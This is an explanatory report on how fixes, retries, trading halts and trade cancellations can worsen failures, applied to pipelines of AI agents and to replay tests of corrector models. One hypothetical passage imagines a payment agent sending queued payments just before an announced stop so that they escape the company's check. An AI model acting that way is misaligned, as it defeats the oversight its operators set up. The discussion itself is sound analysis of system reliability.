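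Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, explain how two components can keep each other from recovering, even when each is doing something that would help if the other were working normally. In their model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30 new ones. Clients resend an unanswered request every four steps. Once 20 requests are being resent, they add five retries per step and use up all the spare capacity. With more than 20, the queue grows. The server then spends time on repeated copies of requests it has already answered, while newer requests wait and cause further retries.

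They prove that, in their model, such a failure requires a cycle in which each component's action can disturb the next. A pipeline drawn without loops can still contain such a cycle. For example, work may flow only from A to B, but if A resends a task whenever B is late, B's delays increase the load A puts on B.

Besides overload, the result can be oscillation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a self-sustaining failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, as the errors do in Itkin's model of late corrections.

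### Three tries at each of three layers

Suppose the software that connects agent B to its language model tries each call up to three times in all, B tries each step up to three times, and the orchestrator runs B up to three times. If the model is unavailable, one order produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. With *n* layers that each try *k* times, the number is *kⁿ*, so two more layers would raise it to 243. If only one layer retried, the order would produce three calls.

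Such layers are common in ordinary software. An article in ACM Queue gives the example of a file-storage system that depends on a coordination service, which depends on the internet's address system. Each has its own timeouts and retries.

Fewer calls are needed if some succeed. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of calls per order is (1 − *p*²⁷)/(1 − *p*).

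| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per order |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 99% | 23.8 |
| 100% | 27.0 |

Retries add little load during a minor fault, when they are most likely to work, and the most load when nearly everything is failing. If overload caused the failures, retries make the overload worse. A test with a few random errors would reveal little of this danger.

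### Recovery based on a wrong diagnosis

In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2013) reviewed major outages and found that recovery often worsened or prolonged them. They argue that recovery should first do no harm, and that doing nothing is sometimes better than risking a wider failure. They don't recommend it as a general policy, because users would then lose data or service after every fault.

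In their clearest case, recovery software mistook a software bug for a hardware fault. On 29 February 2012, the bug prevented some virtual machines from starting on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recovery software shut down the physical servers and moved their virtual machines to healthy ones. The bug moved with them, so the software classed the healthy servers as faulty and shut them down too. Limiting the speed of recovery would have slowed the shutdowns, but stopping them required recognising that the fault was in the virtual machines.

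Protective shutdowns can also make an outage worse. In December 2010, a bug crashed about 20% of Skype's clients, including more than a quarter of the users' computers that served as its directory. As clients restarted and looked for a directory, the remaining directory computers became overloaded and shut down as a protective measure, which pushed their work onto even fewer computers. Guo and colleagues suggest that an overloaded server should keep working at a steady rate and refuse only the excess.

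### Limits on retries and restarts

Limiting retries per request is the simplest safeguard, but it may not be enough. The MongoDB client gave up after four retries, and the database still didn't recover. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that limiting retries doesn't remove the problem in their model.

A shorter queue can help a server recover from overload. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* describes a simulated server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, the server never recovered with a queue limit of 150 requests, but it did with a limit of 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up on a request long before the server reaches it. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which leaves time for an answer, although the shorter queue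 rejects more requests during the surge. An emulation on Amazon's own infrastructure reproduced the failure with the longer queue.

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example four seconds, then eight, then 16. Adding a random delay to each wait keeps clients that failed together from retrying together. If 10,000 programs restart and each waits a random time of up to 100 seconds, the database receives about 100 requests a second instead of 10,000 at once. Backoff ended the overload in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, and Google attributed the surge in June 2025 to a lack of backoff. In the model, serving new requests before retries also ended the overload, without making clients wait longer. The server used 30 units of capacity to answer new requests on time and the other five to clear old ones.

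A retry budget limits retries to a set percentage of new requests. In the same model, a budget of 10% would allow at most three retries for every 30 new requests. The total of 33 is below the capacity of 35, so the backlog would shrink. A budget of 20% would allow a total of up to 36, which exceeds the capacity. The arithmetic supports a small enough budget, but neither the MongoDB experiment nor Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model tested one.

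Those studies didn't test circuit breakers either. In software, a circuit breaker is a rule that temporarily stops calls to a failing service, then lets a few through to see whether it has recovered. A circuit breaker might have prevented Facebook's flood of queries. But the Skype outage and Amazon's failovers show that automatic cut-offs can remove capacity when users need it most. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a program that divides traffic among servers) can remove when health checks fail.

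Engineers have more experience reducing load by hand. They did so directly, for example by dropping or slowing requests, in over 55% of the incidents Huang and colleagues collected. Reducing load isn't always enough. In a load test at Twitter, operators cut traffic to more than 20% below a level the service had handled earlier without trouble, and the share of successful requests still fell. A long queue had filled the servers' memory, and freeing that memory slowed them further. The service recovered only after a restart.

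Restarting gradually helped end all three outages, although nobody can know how long a faster restart would have taken. It also meant that AWS kept refusing some requests for new virtual machines for hours after it had renewed the leases.

Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre in London lost power on 20 October. Automatic failover moved its work to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. Power returned to the computer halls at 08:20, but engineers held back services that would have interfered with the repair of storage devices. They began readmitting traffic gradually at 11:45, and most customers' work had recovered by 13:08.

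### How often fixes introduce faults

Published reports cover only a selected sample of outages, so they can't show how often recovery makes an outage worse. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only if an event has a broad and significant effect on customers.

Software histories are better for estimating how often fixes go wrong because they also include fixes that worked. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined post-release fixes to four operating systems. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) cites a study of more than 4,000 security fixes in open-source projects. *RippleGUItester* (2026) counted faulty changes to Firefox, including new features as well as fixes.

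| Changes | Problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system fixes | incorrect, with an effect on users | at least 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Fixes for concurrency bugs in those systems | incorrect | 39% |
| Open-source security fixes | incomplete | about 7% |
| Open-source security fixes | broke something else | about 5% |
| All Firefox changes | introduced a new bug | 12.2% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because an incorrect fix may fail to remove the old bug without adding a new one. The Firefox figure is probably too low, since it leaves out bugs that nobody found or traced to their source. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several programs or of parts of one program, are especially relevant to pipelines. The bug that deleted DynamoDB's addresses was a concurrency bug.

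A faulty fix requires another, which may also be faulty. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines chains in which each repair of a broken feature broke another. If later fixes are no riskier than the first, 100 bugs will require about 118 fixes when 15% of fixes need a further fix, and about 132 when 24% do.

Some faulty fixes do roughly the opposite of what developers intended. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a security patch that added a check on device names. The check rejected most valid names, which created a new way for the system to deny service. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the affected files.

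A fix can also work as intended and still make the next outage worse. After an outage at Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find out why load had spiked. During the next spike, the logging made each retry take more work and caused further retries. After a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB, engineers decided that its storage servers should keep retrying indefinitely. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can strengthen the same loop that sustained that outage.

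### What carries over to agents

Load affects a pipeline of agents in much the same way, because agents also have limited capacity, queues and timeouts. Suppose the invoice company has to recheck 30,000 old orders. Its agents can handle 35 orders a minute, and 30 new ones arrive each minute. If all the old orders go to the front of a single queue, a new order will wait more than 14 hours. If the agents handle new orders first, those are not delayed, but the agents can recheck only five old orders a minute and need 100 hours to finish. The monthly report could contain wrong figures for four days, so the company may want to start with the largest old orders.

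According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), retry storms are a common source of outages in request-and-response systems. Such systems include low-volume ones for health checks and settings, so a retry storm doesn't require heavy traffic.

Agents also share dependencies, especially language models. Google Cloud reports that on 27 February 2026, a change to a safety filter used by all Gemini models led to about two hours of overload errors, which also affected Google products that depended on those models. Switching an agent from one Gemini model to another might not have helped, since they all used the same filter.

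The comparison is less useful when agents pass on a wrong meaning. Facebook's servers rejected the bad setting, and their repeated attempts to replace it caused the overload. Agent B instead accepts a total of 900 dollars, approves the order and passes it on at normal speed. Error counts and response times stay normal, so they don't trigger backoff, queue limits or circuit breakers. The Azure outage is a closer match, because the recovery software misidentified the source of a fault and spread the fault as a result. Even there, the problem was visible because servers crashed.

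Restarting is also less effective against wrong information. It cleared the queues at AWS, but a restarted agent may load the same stale conclusions from memory.

A gradual rollout can still limit the harm from a wrong correction if someone checks the results along the way. After the June 2025 outage, Google committed to rolling out global data changes in steps, with time between steps to detect problems. The invoice company could let a new version of agent A read one order in a hundred, and compare its totals with the invoices before using it for the rest. Checking only that the agents are still running would not catch a misread total.

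## Market crashes, trading halts and cancelled trades

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, released new code to a few servers at a time in the last days of July 2012. The code went into use on 1 August, and within 45 minutes Knight had made trades that cost it more than $460 million. One of its attempts to stop the losses made the problem worse.

Financial markets resemble pipelines in that trading programs act on one another's orders and prices. Exchanges sometimes correct a market by halting it while these programs are still trading, or by cancelling trades afterwards. Unlike the agents at the invoice company, the programs belong to competing firms. Some of these corrections are unusually well documented because regulators can demand the firms' records.

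### Knight Capital removes the code that worked

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the losses arose. Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges from eight servers. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

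The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that switched the function on. But a technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers. On 1 August, the flag made seven servers run the new function, and they handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that customers no longer needed.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still had the flag set, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The SEC's order doesn't separate the losses before the removal from those after it, so it's unclear how much the attempted fix added to the losses.

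Restoring the previous version is normally a sensible response to a bad update, but this update had changed both the code and the meaning of the flag, and the staff reversed only the code. The invoice company could make the same mistake if a new version of A reports amounts in cents, someone updates C to match, and someone later restores only C's old version. C would then read 90,000 cents as 90,000 dollars and pay the supplier a hundred times too much.

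Knight could have stopped the unwanted orders without diagnosing the fault by disconnecting the servers from the market. But its staff had no guidance on when to do that, and the program did not compare the orders it sent with the orders it received. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when a trading desk kept using test data after a disaster drill, and it had responded mainly by fixing that desk's system. Knight later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

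### A five-second pause on 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's losses, a futures exchange did interrupt a falling market without waiting to learn why it was falling. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together, and their findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Prices had already been falling that day. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The investor's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-speed traders began trading contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini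 trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini fell 5% within four and a half minutes. SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index, fell 6%, partly because some traders were buying the cheaper futures and selling SPY or the shares themselves.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety system stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the system guards against a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and the price stabilised and then began to recover.

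The pause probably helped, because it interrupted any chain of automatic sales and gave buyers time to place orders. But the timing alone is weak evidence of this, because the safety system acts only after a steep fall, when prices may be about to rebound anyway, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause.

The pause didn't calm every linked market. The Institute for Financial Markets argues that it broke the connection between futures and shares, because share traders had no current futures price to compare with for five seconds. Many individual shares and funds kept trading at absurd prices after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

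### Cancelling one side of a trade

After the market closed, the stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body agreed to cancel those trades. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, about 70% of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets and trade like a single share. Many trades at badly depressed prices stood because they fell short of the 60% threshold. Duffy (2010), the futures exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that it had cancelled no trades.

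This difference matters to traders who buy in one market and sell in another. Suppose an ETF that cost 50 dollars at 2:40 drops to 18. A trader buys 1,000 shares and simultaneously sells futures on the same underlying companies at the equivalent of 46 dollars a share. The trader expects to make about 28,000 dollars whether the market rises or falls, because a gain on one side would offset a loss on the other.

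That evening, the stock exchanges cancel the purchase because 18 dollars is 64% below the 2:40 price, but the futures sale stands. If the market has recovered to 49 dollars a share, closing the futures position costs the trader 3,000 dollars. If the trader had paid 21 dollars for the ETF, 58% below the 2:40 price, the exchanges would not have cancelled the purchase. The trader could not have known at the time of the trade where the exchanges would set the threshold.

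The joint investigation found that uncertainty about which trades an exchange will cancel can affect firms' strategies and their willingness to provide liquidity (to stand ready to buy and sell). In interviews, many firms complained about the 60% threshold and how opaquely the exchanges had applied it. If an exchange might cancel the trades on one side of a firm's position, the firm has good reason to stop buying when prices are collapsing, which is when the market most needs buyers. The evidence comes from what firms told investigators, so it shows that the worry was common but not how much trading it prevented.

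Cancelling a trade is a form of compensation, because the exchange can reverse the trade but not what the trader did in response. The same problem arises in a pipeline if two agents' actions offset each other. Suppose one agent buys euros and agent C uses them to pay a foreign supplier. If someone cancels the payment but not the purchase, the company is left with euros it doesn't need.

### 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015

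After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced trading halts for individual securities. Trading in a security usually stops for at least five minutes if the best price from buyers or sellers stays at the edge of an allowed band for 15 seconds. The band moves with the average price over the last five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds, it normally extends 5% above and below that average, or 10% in the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

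On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after worries about China's economy. Exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to The Star's *NYSE calls for coordination among exchanges to ease volatility* (2016). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) cites a research note by SEC staff, which found that 1,058 of the halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. These products had an average of about three halts each, and the remaining 220 halts affected other securities.

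Some ETFs became far cheaper than the shares they held. Nearly a fifth of all ETFs fell by 20% or more, while SPY, the largest, fell 7.8% at its lowest point. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the note's summary, reports that the shares SPY held fell 8%, so SPY was priced about right.

In normal trading, a large discount doesn't last, because traders buy the cheap fund and sell the shares it holds. To do that, they need to know what the shares are worth. WisdomTree's *ETFs Reflecting on August 24 One Year On* argues that repeated halts kept the market from agreeing on a value for the shares. This explanation is plausible, but it also shifts blame away from ETFs, which WisdomTree sells.

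The research note gave no clear cause for the mispricing, and several of the findings suggest that halted shares were at most part of the explanation. Late openings on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) made more prices unavailable than halts did. Five minutes into the trading day, the NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, although traders could still buy and sell those companies' shares elsewhere. Nasdaq's shares had all opened on time, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that QQQ, a fund of Nasdaq-listed companies, had as large a discount as a fund that follows the S&P 500.

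SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for other causes in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, comparing 926 ETFs, 231 of which were halted at least once. The quarter of funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to be halted as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to be halted as the quarter that had lost the fewest. This suggests that heavy selling met too few buyers. But Gerig and Murphy used halts as a sign that a price had moved sharply, so they didn't test whether halts caused further moves. A fund's first halt can't have caused the fall that triggered it, though it might have made other funds harder to value.

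### Halts that slowed the recovery

The research note was more definite about what happened after the falls. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, price limits on NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, restricted how far a fund could rebound after a halt. Nadig notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. So the exchanges were often stopping a return to sensible prices.

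Suppose a fund worth 100 dollars has dropped to 70, and after each five-minute halt it can reopen at most 10% above its last price. It reopens at 77, then 84.70, then 93.17, and reaches 100 only after the fourth halt. Limiting the size of each step can prevent a correction from overshooting, but in this example it also keeps the price too low for 20 minutes.

Stale data also prevented a market-wide halt that might have been more useful. US exchanges stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. The companies in the index had lost about 8%, measured by the latest trades on any exchange, but the published index fell only 5.2%. The index uses prices from each share's home exchange, so for shares that hadn't yet opened on the NYSE, it was still using the previous Friday's closing prices.

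In late January 2016, the NYSE called for exchanges to coordinate their rules. It also suggested longer halts, to give buy and sell orders more time to balance before trading in a share resumed. China had already tried halting its entire stock market at once.

### China's market-wide halt, January 2016

China's trading-halt rule took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that the halt covered index futures and options as well as shares.

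The index crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reports that the first halt on 7 January began at 9:42. The market had opened at 9:30 and closed for the day about half an hour later, so only a few minutes of trading separated the two halts. That evening, the regulator said the rule had amplified volatility and suspended it. By then, prices in Shanghai had fallen 12% since the end of December.

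One explanation is that traders rush to sell when they expect a halt, which researchers call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6% and a trader plans to sell some shares that afternoon. If the index falls one more point, the trader will have to wait until the next day, so it's safer to sell immediately. Other traders reason the same way, and their combined selling causes the halt they were trying to avoid. China's thresholds were only two points apart, so when trading resumed after the first halt, the index was already close to the second threshold.

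### Did traders rush to sell?

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Treacy (2016), in *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*, quotes a Hong Kong sales trader who said investors "rushed to the door" during the first stage on 4 January. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied both days and concluded that the halts delayed the market in finding the right price and contributed to volatility. They also discuss how shortages of buyers and differences in what traders knew affected the pull of the thresholds.

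Research from other countries is divided. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) cites a study of Egypt's stock market in which investors sold more aggressively as prices approached a halt. It also cites work on developed markets that was more favourable to halts with carefully tuned settings.

China's traders had other reasons to sell that week. Quartz's *China's stocks fell so hard on their first day of 2016 trading* (2016) mentions weak factory figures and a falling currency. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was also due to expire on 8 January. Monash Lens reports that some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, which gave other investors a reason to sell first, with or without a halt.

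Separating these explanations requires knowing how quickly the index usually falls from 5% to 7% when no halt is expected. Price records from 2015 show no sign that the market was drawn towards the 7% threshold after reaching the 5% one. This is little evidence against the magnet effect, though it has sometimes been used as an argument against it, because the rule didn't exist yet and traders had no halt to fear. The rule later operated for only four days and triggered on two, which is too few to settle the question. Fear of the halt probably sped up the selling on both days, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the prices alone.

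### Why the 2010 pause may have worked

The three kinds of halt differed in almost every respect.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What kept trading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini, May 2010 | one futures contract | 5 seconds | shares and funds | the contract's price recovered |
| US, August 2015 | individual funds and shares, at different times | at least 5 minutes each | most other funds and shares | repeated halts, many while prices were rising |
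| China, January 2016 | mainland shares, index futures and options | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Hong Kong | a second halt within minutes |

Stopping linked markets together doesn't seem to determine whether prices recover. In 2010 the E-Mini recovered even though shares kept trading, and in China the market fell again even though shares and futures had stopped together. But scattered halts in August 2015 left some investors unsure which securities they could trade.

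A halt's length and predictability may matter more. Five seconds was long enough for programs to send new orders but too short for anyone to worry about being unable to sell. Traders in China could see exactly how close the index was to the next threshold, and those who didn't sell before it was reached had to wait a day. The E-Mini's safety system depended on waiting stop-loss orders, which would have been much harder for other traders to predict. For cancelled trades, however, predictability seems to help, because firms were uneasy about being unable to predict the rule.

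The reason for the fall may matter most. In May 2010, one program was selling without regard to price, and a short pause gave other traders a chance to notice that the E-Mini had become cheap. In January 2016, many investors had reasons to think that Chinese shares were worth less than before. A 15-minute halt didn't change those reasons, so the selling resumed when trading did. A pause can help when a price is wrong, but it only delays a move towards the right price. There are too few cases to show which of these differences was decisive.

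### Agents that share a goal

A rush before a halt requires traders who gain by acting before others. Agents in a pipeline usually work towards the same goal, and B gains nothing by approving an order before someone stops C. A similar rush could still happen if an agent has a target of its own. For example, if C has been told to pay every supplier on time and the company announces that it will stop all payments at 5 p.m. to check the invoices, C might send the remaining payments at 4:55, including the ones the company wanted to check. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI agents do this, or whether the effects of market halts occur in pipelines at all. Until one does, it would be safer to block the payments first and announce the check afterwards.

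The other problems don't depend on rivalry. Knight's old code misread a flag that the firm's staff had redefined, and the S&P 500 would have understated the fall even if every trader had wanted the same thing. A monitor that stops all work when more than 7% of agents' latest results fail a check could repeat the second mistake. If an agent is late and the monitor counts yesterday's good result as today's, the failure rate will look too low. The monitor should leave that agent out of the calculation and raise an alert if too many results are missing.

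## Testing a correction by replaying the run

Developers can often test the effects of a correction by rerunning the pipeline with and without it. Suppose agent A has misread the 1,900-dollar invoice as 900. The developers restore the pipeline to the moment before agent B reads the figure, change it to 1,900, and let the later agents continue. They also run a placebo replay, which starts from the same moment but leaves the 900 in place. If the two versions differ consistently over many replays, the correction caused the difference.

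*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that records every call the agents make to a language model or a tool, together with the answer. To replay a run, the software restarts the agents and answers their calls from the record, as long as each call matches the recorded one. It switches back to live models and tools at the point of the correction, so everything before that point is the same in every replay.

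### Why a plain rerun is not enough

Agents often get a different result from the same starting point. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs of three multi-agent systems and ran each task three more times at the models' lowest randomness setting. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. If someone had corrected an agent before each rerun, the correction would have seemed to break about half of the runs, even if it had no effect.

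Reruns can also make a useless correction look good, because some succeed by chance. When Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs up to three times without any guidance, 6.9% eventually succeeded, compared with 4.3% when the agents were asked to reflect on their mistakes and 3.7% when they were given a critic's advice. One of the lucky reruns was for a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The web pages the agents opened didn't contain the data. In the rerun, the agents guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the scoring program accepted it.

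*MASIF* includes placebo replays of Magentic-One, a system in which a manager directs agents that browse the web and read files. Of the runs that had originally succeeded, only 36.7% succeeded again in a placebo replay, and 40.4% succeeded after a correction. The correction therefore made almost no difference relative to the placebo, although comparing it with the original runs would suggest that it made about 60% of the successful runs fail.

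### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the placebo into a score for correctors. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it refunds late deliveries, handles product recalls and records damaged stock. After it fails a task, another language model reads the whole record and chooses one step and one replacement action. The score, called causal repair, is

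ρ(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

- *t* is the chosen step, *a*′ the replacement action and *a*ₜ the agent's original action.
- *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the agent completes the task in continuation *j*, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *k* is the number of continuations, which was five with the replacement and five with the original action.

If the agent succeeds in all five continuations after the correction and in one of five after the placebo, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 80 points.

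Canale and Soulis used only failures that were unlikely to go away by chance. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and then at least four of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 correctors, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The scores don't establish a ranking, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

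The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction. In the replays used for selection, the 62 failed runs succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but when Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action from a random step, the runs succeeded 27.7% of the time. Part of that gap arises because they selected failures that had done badly in the earlier replays. But the starting step also matters, because an agent that restarts before reading the relevant policy gets another chance to read it, which an agent that restarts later may not get.

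The control can also change which corrector looks better. The agent succeeded after 48.7% of GPT-6 Luna's corrections and 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But it would have succeeded without the correction in about 12% of Luna's cases and 3% of Opus's, so Opus had the higher causal repair, at 42.9 points compared with Luna's 37.1.

In one case, a correction turned a right action into a wrong one. The agent had issued the correct refunds but had sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven correctors replaced the email, after which the agent succeeded every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a correct refund of 2.66 euros to 12.26. The agent then failed all five continuations, whereas it failed two of five after the placebo. Despite the small sample, the wrong refund clearly caused the failures, because the task required exact refunds and the agent couldn't take one back.

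These scores probably overstate how much corrections help with ordinary failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more cases from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts, it produced only three failures that recurred on fresh attempts, and it succeeded at each of those three tasks in at least 60% of placebo replays. For an agent like that, a retry may work nearly as well as a correction.

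### Corrections to runs that were going well

Testing a corrector only on failed runs doesn't measure how often it would interfere with good ones. Canale and Soulis therefore also tested five models as live supervisors. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run. It wasn't told whether the run would succeed. Of the 87 runs, 62 were the failures from the main test and 25 had succeeded.

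The supervisor lost 5 points for each intervention, and the intervention's effect was again measured against a placebo replay. The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and raised success there by 31 to 46 points. They also intervened needlessly in one to eight of the 25 good runs. The average effect on the good runs was between 0.0 and +0.8 points, so these needless corrections did no measurable harm. The supervisors had mostly issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task.

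This evidence is encouraging but limited. The five supervisors made only 17 needless interventions in total. Canale and Soulis also kept only good runs that succeeded in at least four of five placebo replays, which excluded the fragile successes that a correction would be most likely to disrupt. Each run had only one working agent, so no other agent could have relied on the output that the supervisor replaced.

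### Other replay experiments

*MASIF* did test multi-agent systems. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looked for local mistakes in 50 successful and 50 failed runs of each of seven set-ups. It wrote a correction for each mistake, and the agents continued from there. The table shows how many runs ended in success.

| System and test | Failed runs, placebo | Failed runs, corrected | Successful runs, placebo | Successful runs, corrected |
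|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 40.4% |
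| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% | 39.2% |

Corrections clearly rescued failed runs in the first four set-ups. Among runs that had originally succeeded, they lowered the success rate in four set-ups and raised it in three, with an average change of −1 point. The largest drop, 6.3 points for MetaGPT, amounts to about three runs in 50 and could be due to chance. Gemini's knowledge may explain some of the rescues, because a correction written by a strong model can include the answer. Canale and Soulis guarded against this by deleting or shortening any free text in a replacement action.

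Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, also worked with multi-agent systems, but changed only the manager's plan or its instructions to other agents. They let the agents continue three times after each change. The agents succeeded in 17.6% of continuations on two sets of web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on school mathematics. *DoVer* doesn't report a placebo replay, but *MASIF* provides a rough substitute for the mathematics because it used the same agent framework and the same test. Failed mathematics runs in *MASIF* succeeded 42.1% of the time after a placebo, so unaided recovery might account for most of *DoVer*'s 49.0%. On the web tasks, the *MASIF* placebo rescued only 2.7% of failures, so the changes probably caused more of the improvement there. The comparison is inconclusive because the two studies used different failed runs and partly different models.

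Ma and colleagues also found that agents often didn't carry out a corrected instruction. The manager told one web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. In 29% to 67% of cases on the web tasks, the researchers couldn't tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or the agents had failed to act on it. A replay should therefore record whether the next agent used the correction.

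*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaced steps in the failed runs of single agents. A language model wrote up to three alternatives for each step, and the step counted as responsible for the failure if any of them led to success. By this standard, 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) were repaired. The standard is lenient, because an agent that recovers by luck in 10% of continuations has a 27% chance of recovering at least once in three tries. For the browsing tasks, which account for 181 of the repairs, a language model predicted whether the changed run would succeed, and nobody reran it. The model that wrote the alternatives had also seen the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. CausalFlow is therefore better for finding steps worth examining than for measuring the effects of a correction.

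In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", resent the user's recorded later messages, and let the assistant write new replies. In 40 conversations with one model, they compared 219 such edits with unedited replays. The edit improved the final score in 57 cases, left it unchanged in 127 and lowered it in 35. This shows that an earlier reply can help or hurt later ones, although the test removed replies rather than correcting them.

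Li and colleagues also replaced all the earlier replies at once. This rescued 303 of 595 failed conversations but broke 195 (14.7%) of 1,329 successful ones. Here they compared the results with the original conversations, so some of the new failures may be ordinary variation.

| Study | What changed | What ran again | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | one action by a single agent | the same agent, five times | original action at the same step |
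| *MASIF* | one mistaken step in a multi-agent run | all agents from that step | original step |
| Ma and colleagues | the manager's plan or instructions | all agents from that point, three times | none reported |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | one step by a single agent, up to three versions | later steps, or a prediction of the result | none reported |
| Li and colleagues | one earlier reply by an assistant | the assistant's later replies | unedited replay, for 40 conversations |

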